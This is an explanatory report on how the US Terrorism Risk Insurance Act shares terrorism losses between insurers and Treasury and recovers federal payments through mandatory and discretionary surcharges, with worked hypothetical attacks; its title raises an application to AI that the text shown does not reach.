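# Post-event recoupment surcharges under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, and whether they could work for AI

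## How the United States shares the cost of a terrorist attack

Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA), the US Treasury pays part of insurers' losses after a large terrorist attack. It can then recover some or all of the money through a surcharge, a percentage that insurers add to the premiums of commercial policies across the country and pass on to the government. The law applies to commercial property and casualty insurance, which businesses buy to cover damage to their premises, injuries to their workers and claims by other people. Congress passed it as a three-year measure and has renewed it four times. The current authorization expires at the end of 2027. The House and Senate have passed different bills to extend it, according to *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026).

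### Why Congress acted

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers generally covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurance companies, bore about two-thirds of that. According to Webel's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2022), a Congressional Research Service study, most reinsurers stopped covering terrorism within months because they had no public data or models for pricing another attack. Commercial insurers had the same problem and had now lost their own protection, so they asked state regulators for permission to exclude terrorism from their policies, and most regulators agreed. Lenders and other parties to big transactions often insist on insurance,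 especially in real estate, construction and energy, and Congress feared that projects would stall without it. It is less clear how much the gap in coverage hurt the economy, and Webel calls the evidence largely anecdotal.

Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers on terms that do not differ materially from their cover for other events. In return, Treasury pays part of any very large loss. The Act does not set a price for the cover. Customers may turn it down, except in workers' compensation policies, which every state requires to include terrorism. In 2019 about 78 percent of policyholders bought terrorism cover, according to Webel. Where state law allows, insurers can exclude some kinds of attack, such as nuclear and biological ones. The program shares only losses that a policy covers, so a business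 with no terrorism cover, or whose cover excludes the attack, gets nothing from it.

### One dollar of loss

If a terrorist attack causes a dollar of damage to an office building whose owner bought terrorism cover, the insurer owes the owner that dollar. A sequence of tests then determines whether Treasury reimburses the insurer for any of it.

The federal government shares the cost of an attack only if the Treasury Secretary certifies it as an act of terrorism, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Treasury Secretary must find that the act was violent or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure, and that it did damage in the United States (or to certain aircraft, ships and diplomatic missions abroad). One or more individuals must also have committed it in an effort to coerce the civilian population or the government, so an industrial accident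 cannot qualify, however much it destroys. An act of war cannot qualify either if Congress has declared the war, except for workers' compensation. The act must also cause more than $5 million in property and casualty insurance losses. Under the statute, as printed in the U.S. Treasury's *Title I of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, the Secretary cannot delegate the certification decision and no court can review it.

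The $5 million test measures the size of the event, so under its rules Treasury counts even losses that policyholders bear because of exclusions and deductibles. Only insured losses count in the later steps. These are losses from a certified act that eligible policies cover and that insurers themselves owe.

Treasury makes no payments for a calendar year unless the whole industry's insured losses from certified acts in that year exceed $200 million, a threshold called the program trigger. The original program had no trigger. Congress introduced one at $50 million for 2006 and raised it in steps until it reached the present figure in 2020. Once losses pass the trigger, it has no effect on the size of Treasury's payments, which depend on how much each insurer has lost relative to its own size.

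Before it can receive federal payments, each insurer must bear losses equal to a deductible of 20 percent of its direct earned premiums for the previous calendar year, across every line of insurance that the Act covers. Treasury calculates the deductible for a whole corporate group, so a large insurer cannot qualify for federal payments sooner by placing its exposed policies in a small subsidiary. The deductible is large relative to terrorism premiums, which the Federal Insurance Office estimates have made up between 1 and 2 percent of all premiums in the eligible lines since 2003. It equals roughly ten to twenty years of an average insurer's income from terrorism cover.

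Above the deductible, Treasury pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses and the insurer pays the other 20 percent. The federal share used to be larger: it stood at 85 percent in 2015 and fell by one point a year until 2020. If $L$ is an insurer's insured losses in a year and $P$ is its eligible premiums in the year before, then, once the industry has passed the trigger and as long as it stays under the annual cap, the federal payment to that insurer is

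$$F = 0.8 \times \max(0,\ L - 0.2P).$$

Suppose an insurer earned $1 billion of eligible premiums last year and an attack costs it $700 million. Its deductible is $200 million, and Treasury pays $400 million of the $500 million above that. The insurer bears the other $100 million plus its deductible, for a total of $300 million in uncompensated losses. The Act allows the insurer to have its own reinsurance for some of these losses, which reduces the federal payment only if the insurer would otherwise recover more than it lost. If the same insurer had lost $150 million, Treasury would have paid it nothing, even if other insurers had enormous losses that year.

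The last limit is an annual cap of $100 billion on the industry's total insured losses, including both what insurers pay and what Treasury pays. Above the cap, Treasury pays nothing, and neither does an insurer that has met its deductible. The Secretary of the Treasury decides how to prorate the payments. Policyholders bear the rest, so insurers must tell them about the cap whenever they offer, sell or renew a policy. The cap is about 1.7 times the insured cost of the September 11 attacks.

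### Which insurers would receive federal money

The deductible makes the federal payment depend on how losses are divided among insurers as well as on their total. If an attack hit every insurer in proportion to its premiums, the industry would have to lose about $65 billion, or 20 percent of its 2025 premiums of $327.0 billion, before Treasury owed anything. A real attack would concentrate losses on the insurers of the buildings it hit, so Treasury would start paying at a much lower total.

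In 2025 the Federal Insurance Office, the Treasury unit that helps run the program, asked insurers to estimate what they would owe under their existing policies after a hypothetical attack in Newark, New Jersey. Their estimates totaled about $1.5 billion, of which Treasury would pay about $281 million. Of that federal money, $276 million would go to captive insurers, which companies set up to insure their own risks, although captives had only $408 million of the losses. Large and medium-sized domestic insurers had $560 million of the losses but would receive nothing, because each insurer's deductible rises with its premiums and none of them would have losses above its deductible.

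The scenario in the 2026 exercise was a combined physical and cyber attack on data centers in Ashburn, Virginia. Insurers projected losses of about $14.6 billion, mostly from cyber policies, and a federal share of about $4.8 billion, spread over every category that took part. Treasury would have paid about a third of the total, compared with less than a fifth in the Newark scenario.

These are insurers' projections, and they leave out liability claims and small insurers, so the true totals would probably be higher. But I see no reason to doubt the pattern, since it follows from the formula.

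### Who pays Treasury back

The Act charges insurers nothing for this protection. Insurers, excluding captives, collected about $64.1 billion for terrorism cover between 2003 and 2025 and paid none of it to Treasury as a fee for the backstop. There is also no federal terrorism fund. The statute appropriates "such sums as may be necessary" to pay the federal share, so after an attack the money would come from general government funds.

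Treasury can recover its payments from the insurance market only through recoupment, a surcharge on later policies. The statute also gives the United States a right of subrogation, which lets it take over the legal claims of those it has paid and pursue whoever is liable for the attack. This right is unlikely to matter much to the budget, because few terrorists have billions of dollars that an American court can reach. How much Treasury must recover through recoupment, and how much more it may choose to recover, depends on the industry retention, which is $58.7 billion for 2026 according to the U.S. Treasury's *IMARA Calculation for Calendar Year 2026 Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2025).

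Terrorism losses can be paid for through pre-funding or a post-event levy. Pre-funding means collecting money before any loss, either as a premium or by building up a fund. A post-event levy is a charge that the government imposes after a loss to recover money already spent. TRIA combines the two. Insurers pay their share of the loss from premiums and capital they already hold, while Treasury pays the federal share without setting money aside in advance, then charges a levy to recover the money.

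Collecting the money after an attack instead of before it changes who pays. Under pre-funding, businesses pay for the protection while they have it. TRIA's surcharge applies to policies in force after the Treasury Secretary sets it, so a company founded the year after an attack would contribute, while one that the attack had put out of business would not. Insurers must collect the surcharge whether or not they received federal money, and from every customer in the eligible lines of insurance, including those who declined terrorism cover. A post-event levy also requires someone who can advance the whole sum at once, and enough remaining customers to repay it.

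### Which policies carry the surcharge

The Act uses one list of insurance lines to determine which losses Treasury shares, which premiums count toward an insurer's deductible, and which policies carry the surcharge. The premiums on those policies are therefore the levy base. The Federal Insurance Office breaks down $289.7 billion of the 2025 premium total by line, and the lines are grouped here into broader classes. The rest belongs to captives and to foreign insurers that sell specialist cover in the United States.

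| Eligible line | What it mainly covers | 2025 premiums ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Other liability | Injury or damage to third parties | 80.3 |
| Workers' compensation, including excess cover | Injuries to employees | 72.4 |
| Commercial multiple peril | Packages of property and liability cover | 63.4 |
| Fire and allied lines | Buildings and contents | 41.5 |
| Inland and ocean marine | Goods in transit, movable equipment, ships | 21.8 |
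| Products liability | Harm from goods sold | 5.2 |
| Aircraft | Aircraft damage and liability | 2.8 |
| Boiler and machinery | Equipment breakdown | 2.3 |

Commercial cyber insurance is also eligible when insurers write it within one of these lines, and the statute explicitly includes directors' and officers' liability insurance.

Congress excluded commercial automobile, professional liability and medical malpractice insurance from the Act. It also excluded reinsurance; life, health, crop, federal flood, mortgage, title and financial guaranty insurance; surety bonds; burglary and theft cover; and farm owners' package policies. The Act doesn't cover personal policies, such as home insurance.

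The surcharge applies only to eligible commercial policies, so the common description of it as falling on "all commercial policyholders", which the Federal Insurance Office also uses, is only approximately right. A trucking company would pay the surcharge on its workers' compensation and warehouse policies but not on its truck insurance, which may well be its largest premium. A surgeon's practice would pay it on its office policy but not on its malpractice cover. Most businesses hold at least one eligible policy and so would pay something, but their shares would not be proportional to their total spending on insurance. A company that carries a risk without insurance would pay no surcharge on that risk, because it pays no premium on it.

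### A program without a claim

No Treasury Secretary has ever certified an act of terrorism under TRIA, although the country has had terrorist attacks since the law passed. Hemenway reported on September 29, 2026 that a certified event had never triggered the program. Mike Flood, the House bill's sponsor, told colleagues the same in June, as quoted in Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* (2026). After the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, the President spoke of an act of terror, but Webel notes that insured losses in the eligible lines stayed below the $5 million minimum for certification.

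Treasury has therefore never paid an insurer under the program or collected a surcharge from a policyholder. The rules are detailed enough to calculate what each side would owe, but there is no evidence from the program on how quickly a Secretary would certify an attack or how businesses would react to a new insurance charge in the years afterward.

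## Mandatory recoupment: a concentrated attack worked through

Treasury has never paid a claim under the program, so we can only show how recoupment would work by applying the rules to hypothetical attacks. The examples below assume an industry retention of $50 billion, a round number somewhat below the $58.7 billion that applies in 2026. That retention implies about $250 billion of eligible premiums a year. Most of the examples involve losses concentrated among a few insurers, which is the more likely pattern and the one that produces the largest surcharge.

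### The formula

The amount that Treasury must recover depends on totals for the whole industry over a calendar year. Let $L$ be insured losses from certified acts in that year. Let $U$ be uncompensated losses, the part of $L$ that Treasury does not reimburse. Let $R$ be the industry retention. In section 103(e) of the Act, as the U.S. Treasury prints it, Congress instructed Treasury to take the smaller of $R$ and $L$ and find the difference between that figure and $U$. The result is the mandatory recoupment amount, $M$:

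$$M = \max(0,\ \min(R, L) - U).$$

Treasury must then collect 1.4 times $M$ through the surcharge, a markup that lowered the program's cost in official budget estimates.

The retention is the amount of loss that Congress wants the private market to bear ultimately. Treasury has to recover money from policyholders only if insurers have borne less than that amount, and policyholders then make up the shortfall. Apart from the markup, they never have to repay more than Treasury paid out, because when total losses are smaller than the retention, the formula uses total losses instead, and total losses minus uncompensated losses equals the federal payment.

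The zero in the formula is an interpretation. Congress called $M$ only a "difference" and set no floor, and Treasury used the same word in its rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*, 2024). If insurers' own losses exceed the retention, the difference is negative, which Webel takes to mean that mandatory recoupment does not apply. Any other reading seems unworkable, since the Act has no procedure for paying a negative surcharge to policyholders.

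Insured losses ($L$) include the direct cost of handling claims, such as investigating them and defending policyholders in court. They exclude an insurer's salaries and overhead, punitive damages, and anything an insurer pays beyond its policy limits. Uncompensated losses ($U$) include losses that private reinsurers reimburse. In the Treasury exercise about an attack on data centers in Ashburn, insurers projected $9.7 billion of uncompensated losses, but reinsurers would have paid about $4.1 billion of that. Part of what the "market" bears under the formula therefore falls on reinsurers, which pay no surcharge and may be based abroad.

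### How Treasury sets the retention

The original Act set the retention at $10 billion for the first years of the program. Congress had raised it to $27.5 billion by 2007 and left it there through 2014. The 2015 reauthorization added $2 billion a year, starting in 2015, until the retention reached $37.5 billion in 2019. Since 2020 the retention has depended on the size of the insurance market, because it equals the sum of all insurers' deductibles, averaged over the previous three years.

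Treasury's rule sets each year's retention at 20 percent of the average annual eligible premiums that insurers reported to it in the three previous calendar years. Treasury must publish the figure by December 31 of the year before it applies. Insurers report each year's premiums in the following year, so the 2026 retention uses premiums from 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to Treasury, these were $269.5 billion, $291.4 billion and $319.2 billion. Their average is $293.4 billion, so the retention is $58.7 billion.

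Treasury calls this figure the IMARA, short for the statute's term, "insurance marketplace aggregate retention amount". The table's values up to 2014 and for 2022 come from Webel. Most of the other recent values come from Treasury's yearly notices, including *IMARA Calculation for Calendar Year 2021 under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*, *IMARA Calculation for Calendar Year 2024 Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2023) and *IMARA Calculation for Calendar Year 2025 Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024). The values for 2020 and 2023 are estimates based on premiums in nearby years.

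| Year | Industry retention ($ billions) |
|---|---|
| 2002–2003 | 10.0 |
| 2004 | 12.5 |
| 2005 | 15.0 |
| 2006 | 25.0 |
| 2007–2014 | 27.5 |
| 2015 | 29.5 |
| 2016 | 31.5 |
| 2017 | 33.5 |
| 2018 | 35.5 |
| 2019 | 37.5 |
| 2020 | about 41 |
| 2021 | 41.7 |
| 2022 | 42.7 |
| 2023 | about 45 |
| 2024 | 48.5 |
| 2025 | 53.4 |
| 2026 | 58.7 |

The retention has grown by about 41 percent since 2021, without a vote in Congress, because commercial premiums have grown. Premiums for 2023 to 2025 imply a retention of about $62.5 billion for 2027. The annual cap on insured losses has stayed at $100 billion since 2002. The retention was a tenth of the cap at the start of the program and is now almost three-fifths of it, so Treasury would have to recover all of its money after a much wider range of attacks.

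This will probably continue if Congress extends the program. According to *Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance*, a summary by the Real Estate Roundtable, a property industry group, the Senate's bill keeps the core structure and the House's bill mainly changes the rules on certification. Both would extend the program through 2034.

### Three attacks on the same insurers

Suppose that an attack falls on insurers with $25 billion of eligible premiums between them, a tenth of the illustrative market. Their deductibles add up to $5 billion, and each of them loses more than its own deductible. If $D$ is the total of their deductibles and $F$ is the total federal payment, then

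$$U = D + 0.2(L - D), \qquad F = 0.8(L - D).$$

If the attack causes $20 billion of insured losses, these insurers bear the first $5 billion and a fifth of the other $15 billion. Their uncompensated losses are $8 billion, and Treasury pays $12 billion. Because total losses are below the $50 billion retention, the formula uses the losses instead, and $M$ is $20 billion minus $8 billion, or $12 billion. Treasury must recover everything it paid, and with the markup it must collect $16.8 billion.

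A $50 billion loss equals the retention. The insurers bear $14 billion and Treasury pays $36 billion. Again, $M$ equals the whole federal payment, and Treasury must collect $50.4 billion.

If losses are $80 billion, insurers bear $20 billion and Treasury pays $60 billion. Because losses now exceed the $50 billion retention, the formula subtracts the insurers' uncompensated $20 billion from the retention. $M$ is therefore $30 billion, half of what Treasury paid, and Treasury must collect $42 billion.

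| Insured losses ($ billions) | Uncompensated losses | Federal payments | Mandatory recoupment amount | Treasury must collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 16.8 |
| 50 | 14 | 36 | 36 | 50.4 |
| 80 | 20 | 60 | 30 | 42.0 |

Using the actual 2026 retention of $58.7 billion would change only the last row. The mandatory recoupment amount for the $80 billion attack would be $38.7 billion, and Treasury would have to collect about $54 billion. With the 2014 retention of $27.5 billion and today's 80 percent federal share, the mandatory amount would be only $7.5 billion. The increase in the retention has moved much of the cost of such an attack from taxpayers to policyholders.

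Because of the markup, Treasury can collect more than it paid. Ignoring interest, it would gain $4.8 billion after the $20 billion attack and $14.4 billion after the $50 billion attack. After the $80 billion attack, it would lose $18 billion if it collected only what the law requires. With these insurers and this retention, it would break even after an attack of about $63 billion.

### Why the required recovery rises and then falls

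For losses up to the retention, $M$ equals the federal payment. Treasury pays 80 cents of each extra dollar of loss and must recover all 80. In this range the government is in effect a lender. Webel describes its role after a medium-sized loss as spreading the cost over time and across the whole industry and its customers.

Above the retention, the formula becomes

$$M = R - U = R - 0.8D - 0.2L.$$

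The retention, $R$, is fixed, but insurers pay 20 cents of each extra dollar of loss. This brings their uncompensated losses closer to the retention, so policyholders have a smaller shortfall to make up. If the attack causes $80 billion of losses instead of $50 billion, insurers' own losses rise by $6 billion, the mandatory amount falls by $6 billion, and federal payments rise by $24 billion. The Secretary can choose whether to recover the other $30 billion of federal payments after the larger attack.

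Under the mandatory rules, policyholders therefore pay the most when an attack causes losses equal to the retention. A larger attack on the same insurers leads to a smaller required surcharge, even though it does more damage and costs Treasury more.

$M$ declines slowly when the extra losses fall on insurers that have already used up their deductibles. In the example, it would not reach zero until losses were $230 billion, more than twice the annual cap. $M$ falls faster if a bigger attack also affects more insurers, because a dollar of loss within a deductible adds a full dollar to uncompensated losses, while a dollar above a deductible adds only 20 cents.

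Webel's own illustration works this way, assuming that deductibles always make up 30 percent of insured losses and using the 2022 retention of $42.7 billion. The mandatory amount peaks at $23.9 billion when losses equal the retention, then falls to $9.7 billion at losses of $75 billion and to zero at about $97 billion, just under the cap. Webel's assumption is better for an attack that reaches new insurers as it grows, while the fixed $5 billion of deductibles suits one that destroys more property covered by the same insurers.

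Smaller attacks would probably leave a larger share of the loss with insurers than either example assumes. In the Federal Insurance Office exercises, losses within insurers' deductibles, which insurers and their reinsurers would have paid, made up about 77 percent of the total for the Newark attack and about 58 percent for the Ashburn attack. These shares were high partly because some of the affected insurers would not have used up their deductibles.

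Total losses in both exercises were far below the retention, so Treasury would have had to recover all of its payments plus the markup. It would have collected about $394 million after the Newark attack and about $6.8 billion after the Ashburn attack.

### The same loss spread across most of the market

Now suppose the $80 billion loss falls on insurers with $200 billion of premiums, or four-fifths of the illustrative market. Their deductibles total $40 billion, and again each insurer loses more than its deductible. They bear the first $40 billion and a fifth of the rest, or $48 billion in total, and Treasury pays the other $32 billion. The mandatory amount is $50 billion minus $48 billion, or $2 billion, and Treasury must collect 140 percent of that, or $2.8 billion.

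| $ billions | Concentrated loss | Dispersed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Insured losses | 80 | 80 |
| Deductibles of the affected insurers | 5 | 40 |
| Uncompensated losses | 20 | 48 |
| Federal payments | 60 | 32 |
| Mandatory recoupment amount | 30 | 2 |
| Treasury must collect | 42 | 2.8 |
| Treasury's shortfall after mandatory recoupment | 18 | 29.2 |

Both attacks destroy the same amount of insured property, but the required surcharge is fifteen times larger when the loss is concentrated. With the actual 2026 retention, the gap would be smaller. Treasury would have to collect about $54 billion after the concentrated attack and about $15 billion after the dispersed one.

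The deductibles that the attack does not reach explain why. If premiums are steady, the retention equals the sum of every insurer's deductible, which is $50 billion here. The concentrated attack uses $5 billion of that and leaves $45 billion untouched. The affected insurers also pay $15 billion as their 20 percent share, so the surcharge has to cover the remaining $30 billion. The dispersed attack leaves only $10 billion of deductibles untouched, and the affected insurers' 20 percent share is $8 billion, so the surcharge has to cover only $2 billion.

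The last row of the table shows a smaller shortfall for Treasury after the concentrated attack, even though Treasury pays out almost twice as much. The markup explains the whole difference. Without it, Treasury would be short by $30 billion in both cases, which is the amount by which losses exceed the retention. This is because spreading the loss over more insurers reduces the federal payment and the mandatory recovery by the same amount. But policyholders pay an extra 40 cents on each dollar of mandatory recovery, so the markup raises more when the loss is concentrated and the recovery is larger.

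For the mandatory amount on an $80 billion loss to fall to zero, the affected insurers would need combined deductibles of $42.5 billion, or 85 percent of the market. A bomb could hardly spread losses that widely. A cyberattack on software or cloud services that businesses across the country use is more likely to, since 147 insurers reported cyber policies in Treasury's 2025 data collection, with combined limits of $1.94 trillion. Even so, the Ashburn exercise, where most losses were cyber, came nowhere near the retention.

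If an attack hit every insurer in proportion to its premiums, mandatory recoupment would not apply in 2026. Insurers would have to lose about $65 billion, the sum of their deductibles, before Treasury paid anything, and that is more than the retention, which is based on older, lower premiums. If premiums fell for several years, the retention would be based on older, higher premiums and would exceed the sum of current deductibles.

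The date of an attack can also matter as much as its spread, because each calendar year has its own retention. Suppose two attacks each cause $40 billion of losses, on separate groups of insurers with $5 billion of deductibles per group. Treasury pays $28 billion for each attack, whether or not they happen in the same year. If they happen in different years, with a $50 billion retention in both, each loss is below the retention and Treasury must recover all $56 billion. If they happen in the same year, the combined $80 billion loss is above the retention. Insurers bear $24 billion, and Treasury must recover only the remaining $26 billion of the retention. With the markup, policyholders owe $78.4 billion if the attacks happen in different years and $36.4 billion if they happen in the same year. The damage and the federal payments are the same in both cases, and I can't find a policy reason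 for the difference.

### Who makes up the difference

Before the markup, the private market bears $50 billion in both versions of the $80 billion attack. In the concentrated case, insurers bear $20 billion and policyholders $30 billion. In the dispersed case, insurers bear $48 billion and policyholders $2 billion. The markup adds $12 billion to policyholders' bill in the concentrated case and $0.8 billion in the dispersed one.

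Insurers that had no losses from the attack contribute nothing from their own funds. Their customers pay the surcharge, which the Code of Federal Regulations excludes from the written premiums that insurers report. The term "industry retention" can therefore mislead, because it suggests that insurance companies as a group absorb losses up to the retention amount.

In the concentrated example, the affected insurers have a tenth of the market. If market shares do not change and every policy carries the same percentage surcharge, nearly $38 billion of the $42 billion comes from customers of insurers that lost nothing. Those insurers keep whatever they have earned from terrorism cover. They might suffer indirectly if higher bills led businesses to buy less insurance, but customers could not avoid the surcharge by switching insurers.

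Congress could instead have charged the unaffected insurers for the deductibles they did not use. That would have put more of the cost on companies that had collected terrorism premiums for years, and less on businesses that had declined terrorism cover. It would also have taken capital from insurers soon after a major attack, when the government would want them to keep selling cover. Insurers would probably have tried to recover the money through higher prices, so policyholders might have paid much of the bill anyway, though insurers would have had to put up the money first and risk not getting it back.

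## Discretionary recoupment: a $100 billion attack worked through

Suppose an attack on the same insurers, which have $25 billion of premiums between them, causes $100 billion of insured losses, the most the program covers in one year. The insurers bear their $5 billion of deductibles and a fifth of the other $95 billion, or $24 billion in total, and Treasury pays $76 billion. The mandatory formula requires Treasury to recover $26 billion, which is the $50 billion retention minus the insurers' $24 billion, or $36.4 billion with the 40 percent markup. The Treasury Secretary may recover all, some or none of the other $50 billion of federal payments.

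As long as some recoupment is mandatory, the size of this discretionary amount does not depend on how the loss is spread among insurers. In the earlier notation, it is

$$F - M = (L - U) - (R - U) = L - R,$$

which is simply the part of the loss above the retention. If nothing is mandatory, the whole federal payment is discretionary, but it is then smaller than $L - R$. Because the program stops at $100 billion of losses, the discretionary amount for one year's attacks can never exceed $50 billion with this retention. With the actual 2026 retention of $58.7 billion, the most it could be is $41.3 billion.

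### What the Secretary must consider

Congress let the Secretary recover whatever additional amounts he or she "believes can be recouped", based on four factors. In the statute, as the U.S. Treasury prints it, these are:

- the ultimate cost to taxpayers of recovering nothing more
- economic conditions in the commercial marketplace, including the insurance industry's capitalization, profitability and investment returns, and the current cycle of the insurance markets
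- the affordability of commercial insurance for small and medium-sized businesses
- any other factor the Secretary considers appropriate.

The second factor matters, even though policyholders pay the surcharge and insurers only pass it on, because insurance prices move in cycles. When insurers have lost capital, they raise prices and sell less cover, and a surcharge then makes scarce insurance even more expensive. The surcharge is a percentage of the premium, so it also rises with prices. If an attack pushed premiums up by 20 percent, the amount customers paid under a 3 percent surcharge would also rise by 20 percent for the same cover.

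Congress gave the factors no weights and set no threshold that would oblige the Secretary to collect. The factors are also likely to conflict when the Secretary has to apply them. A discretionary amount exists only if losses exceed the retention or insurers have already borne that much themselves, and an attack on that scale would probably weaken insurers and raise prices for small businesses. The second and third factors would then weigh most heavily against collecting when the cost to taxpayers is highest.

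Treasury's regulations refer back to the statutory factors without saying how it would apply them. Treasury officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, that the decision would depend on factors specific to the attack, including its location, the size of the federal share and how long collection would take (*Program Changes Have Reduced Federal Fiscal Exposure*, 2020).

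### Three percent a year

The discretionary surcharge on a policy cannot exceed 3 percent of its premium in any year. On $250 billion of premiums, it would raise at most $7.5 billion a year, so recovering $50 billion would take six years and eight months. If premiums grew by 5 percent a year, it would take just under six years. Under the 2026 retention, the amount to recover would be $41.3 billion. On 2025 premiums of $327.0 billion, Treasury could collect up to $9.8 billion a year and recover that amount in a little over four years.

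The Act does not add interest, so slow collection costs Treasury money even if it recovers every dollar. If the government borrows at 4 percent, $50 billion repaid in yearly installments of $7.5 billion is worth only about $43 billion when collection starts.

The 3 percent ceiling once covered both mandatory and discretionary recoupment. According to Webel, Congress removed it for mandatory surcharges in the 2007 reauthorization, which also gave them a deadline. A ceiling and a deadline can easily conflict. Under a 3 percent limit, Treasury would need almost seven years to collect the $50.4 billion it must recoup after a $50 billion attack on these insurers. Congress kept the ceiling for discretionary recoupment, which has no deadline. Nothing in the Act requires the Secretary to finish one kind of recoupment before starting the other, so a business could pay well over 3 percent in total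 while both were in effect.

The discretionary surcharge might raise less than 3 percent of premiums. The Secretary must consider its effect on city centers, small businesses and rural areas, and the different terrorism risks of different lines of insurance. If the Secretary reduces a mandatory surcharge for some policyholders on these grounds, the Act requires Treasury to recover the difference through further surcharges. The Act does not require this for discretionary surcharges, and the 3 percent ceiling applies to each policy, so Treasury could not offset one policyholder's discount by charging another 4 percent. If half of the premiums in the illustrative market carried a 2 percent surcharge and the other half 3 percent, collection would take eight years.

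GAO pointed out that the Secretary might cancel the surcharge because businesses would have to pay it for so long. The ceiling keeps each year's charge small, which lengthens the collection period.

### Whether the extra 40 percent counts toward the rest

After the $100 billion attack, Treasury must collect $36.4 billion to satisfy a mandatory recoupment amount of $26 billion. Under the Act and Treasury's rules, the extra $10.4 billion does not reduce the remaining $50 billion that Treasury may recoup at its discretion. That discretionary amount is the $76 billion federal payment minus the $26 billion mandatory amount, before the markup. If the Secretary used both powers in full, policyholders would pay $86.4 billion for $76 billion of federal payments.

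The closest thing to a safeguard in the Code of Federal Regulations is a requirement that Treasury, when it sets the surcharge, consider the likelihood of collecting more than it planned. But Treasury could plan to collect $86.4 billion. The Secretary could still choose to give credit for the markup by stopping the discretionary surcharge once it has raised $39.6 billion.

| $ billions | Insurers bear | Policyholders pay | Treasury's net cost | Years of discretionary surcharge at 3 percent |
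|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory recoupment only | 24 | 36.4 | 39.6 | 0 |
| Discretionary recoupment, with credit for the markup | 24 | 76.0 | 0 | 5.3 |
| Full discretionary recoupment | 24 | 86.4 | −10.4 | 6.7 |

The apparent $10.4 billion profit in the last row may not exist, because the table ignores taxes. Businesses can deduct the surcharge from their taxable income, so Treasury loses some tax revenue when it collects the surcharge. According to GAO, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) explains the 40 percent markup partly as compensation for this lost revenue and partly as payment to the government for bearing risk, although Congress left no substantive record of why it included the markup. If policyholders saved an average of 12 cents in tax for each dollar of surcharge, the profit would disappear. If they all deducted it at the 21 percent corporate rate, $86.4 billion of surcharges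 would be worth only about $68 billion to the government. The true figure would be higher, because nonprofit organizations and local governments also buy commercial insurance and would save no tax. On this view, a Secretary who credited the markup toward the remainder would leave taxpayers well short of full repayment.

### How the shares change with the size of the attack

GAO simulated attacks with insured losses of $5 billion, $25 billion, $50 billion, $75 billion and $100 billion under the program's 2015 and 2020 rules. It assumed in turn that the affected insurers held 25, 35, 55 or 100 percent of all eligible premiums. For attacks of every size, the federal government paid less under the 2020 rules, and more of what it paid fell under mandatory recoupment.

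GAO estimated that if the affected insurers held a quarter of the market, the federal government would pay $76.4 billion for a $100 billion attack under the 2015 rules and $71.8 billion under the 2020 rules. The first two rows below show how the recoupment formula splits those payments. The third row applies GAO's assumptions to 2025 premiums and the 2026 retention.

| Rules in force | Federal payments ($ billions) | Mandatory recoupment amount | Discretionary amount |
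|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 76.4 | 5.9 | 70.5 |
| 2020 | 71.8 | 12.6 | 59.1 |
| 2026 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 41.3 |

In 2015 the Secretary could have forgiven more than 90% of the federal payment after such an attack. The share is now about 60%, because the retention has risen. Industry representatives told GAO that eventually all recoupment could be mandatory. If the retention keeps growing as fast as it has since 2021, that will happen in about 2034, when the retention reaches $100 billion.

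The assumption about which insurers are hit matters as much as the size of the attack. If every insurer had shared the $100 billion loss in proportion to its premiums, GAO's premium estimate for 2020 implies that the federal government would have paid about $47 billion, none of it subject to mandatory recoupment. Webel's illustration, in which deductibles make up 30 percent of losses, gives a similar result at the 2022 retention. Treasury pays $56 billion of a $100 billion loss, and recoupment of the whole sum is discretionary. At the 2026 retention, $14.7 billion of that would be subject to mandatory recoupment.

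Treasury has no discretion over recoupment after smaller attacks. In 2019 it asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack in San Francisco, and GAO calculated how the losses would be shared under the 2020 rules. Of $39.7 billion in total losses, businesses would have kept $22.8 billion through their policy deductibles and other retained risk. Insurers would have borne about $12.5 billion and the federal government about $4.4 billion, all of which Treasury would have had to recover. Treasury officials doubted the figure for businesses, which they could not verify and thought might be too high. But insurers told GAO that some large businesses do keep a lot of the risk on prominent buildings to reduce the cost of insuring them. Those businesses would bear their own losses and also pay the surcharge.

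### Losses above $100 billion

Suppose instead that the attack causes $150 billion of insured losses, all on insurers that have used up their deductibles. The federal payment is still $76 billion, insurers still bear $24 billion, and both recoupment amounts are unchanged. The other $50 billion falls on policyholders whose insurers do not pay their claims in full.

Treasury divides the available money by setting a percentage that insurers apply to each unsettled claim. In this case it would be about two-thirds, so a business with a $3 million claim would receive about $2 million. The Secretary must tell Congress within 15 days of certifying the attack whether losses are likely to pass $100 billion. If it is too early to set a percentage, Treasury may pause claim payments for up to two weeks, or set a deliberately low interim percentage and raise it later if money is left.

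The rules favor claimants who are paid early. A full and final settlement remains valid if it was signed before the percentage takes effect, and a business that has already received more than its share keeps the money. An insurer that has not yet used up its deductible remains liable up to that amount, so its customers may recover more than other insurers' customers with identical losses.

One risk-modeling firm told GAO that losses from conventional attacks had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of exceeding the cap in any year. A nuclear or biological attack could do far more damage, but most of it would be uninsured and would not count toward the cap. Industry representatives still expected the government to help businesses with losses above the cap. Congress would have to approve that money separately, and Treasury could not recover it through the surcharge, because its rules limit recoupment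 to what the program has paid insurers.

### Protecting the economy or forgiving the debt

Discretion is useful after a very large attack. Insurance prices were already rising before September 11, 2001, and the losses pushed them up further. A fixed repayment schedule would have added a surcharge to those bills whatever the state of the economy. The discretionary part has no deadline, so a Secretary could wait several years, until insurers had rebuilt their capital and prices had fallen, before starting to collect. Nobody can set the right date in advance, because it depends on the kind of attack and what else is going wrong at the time.

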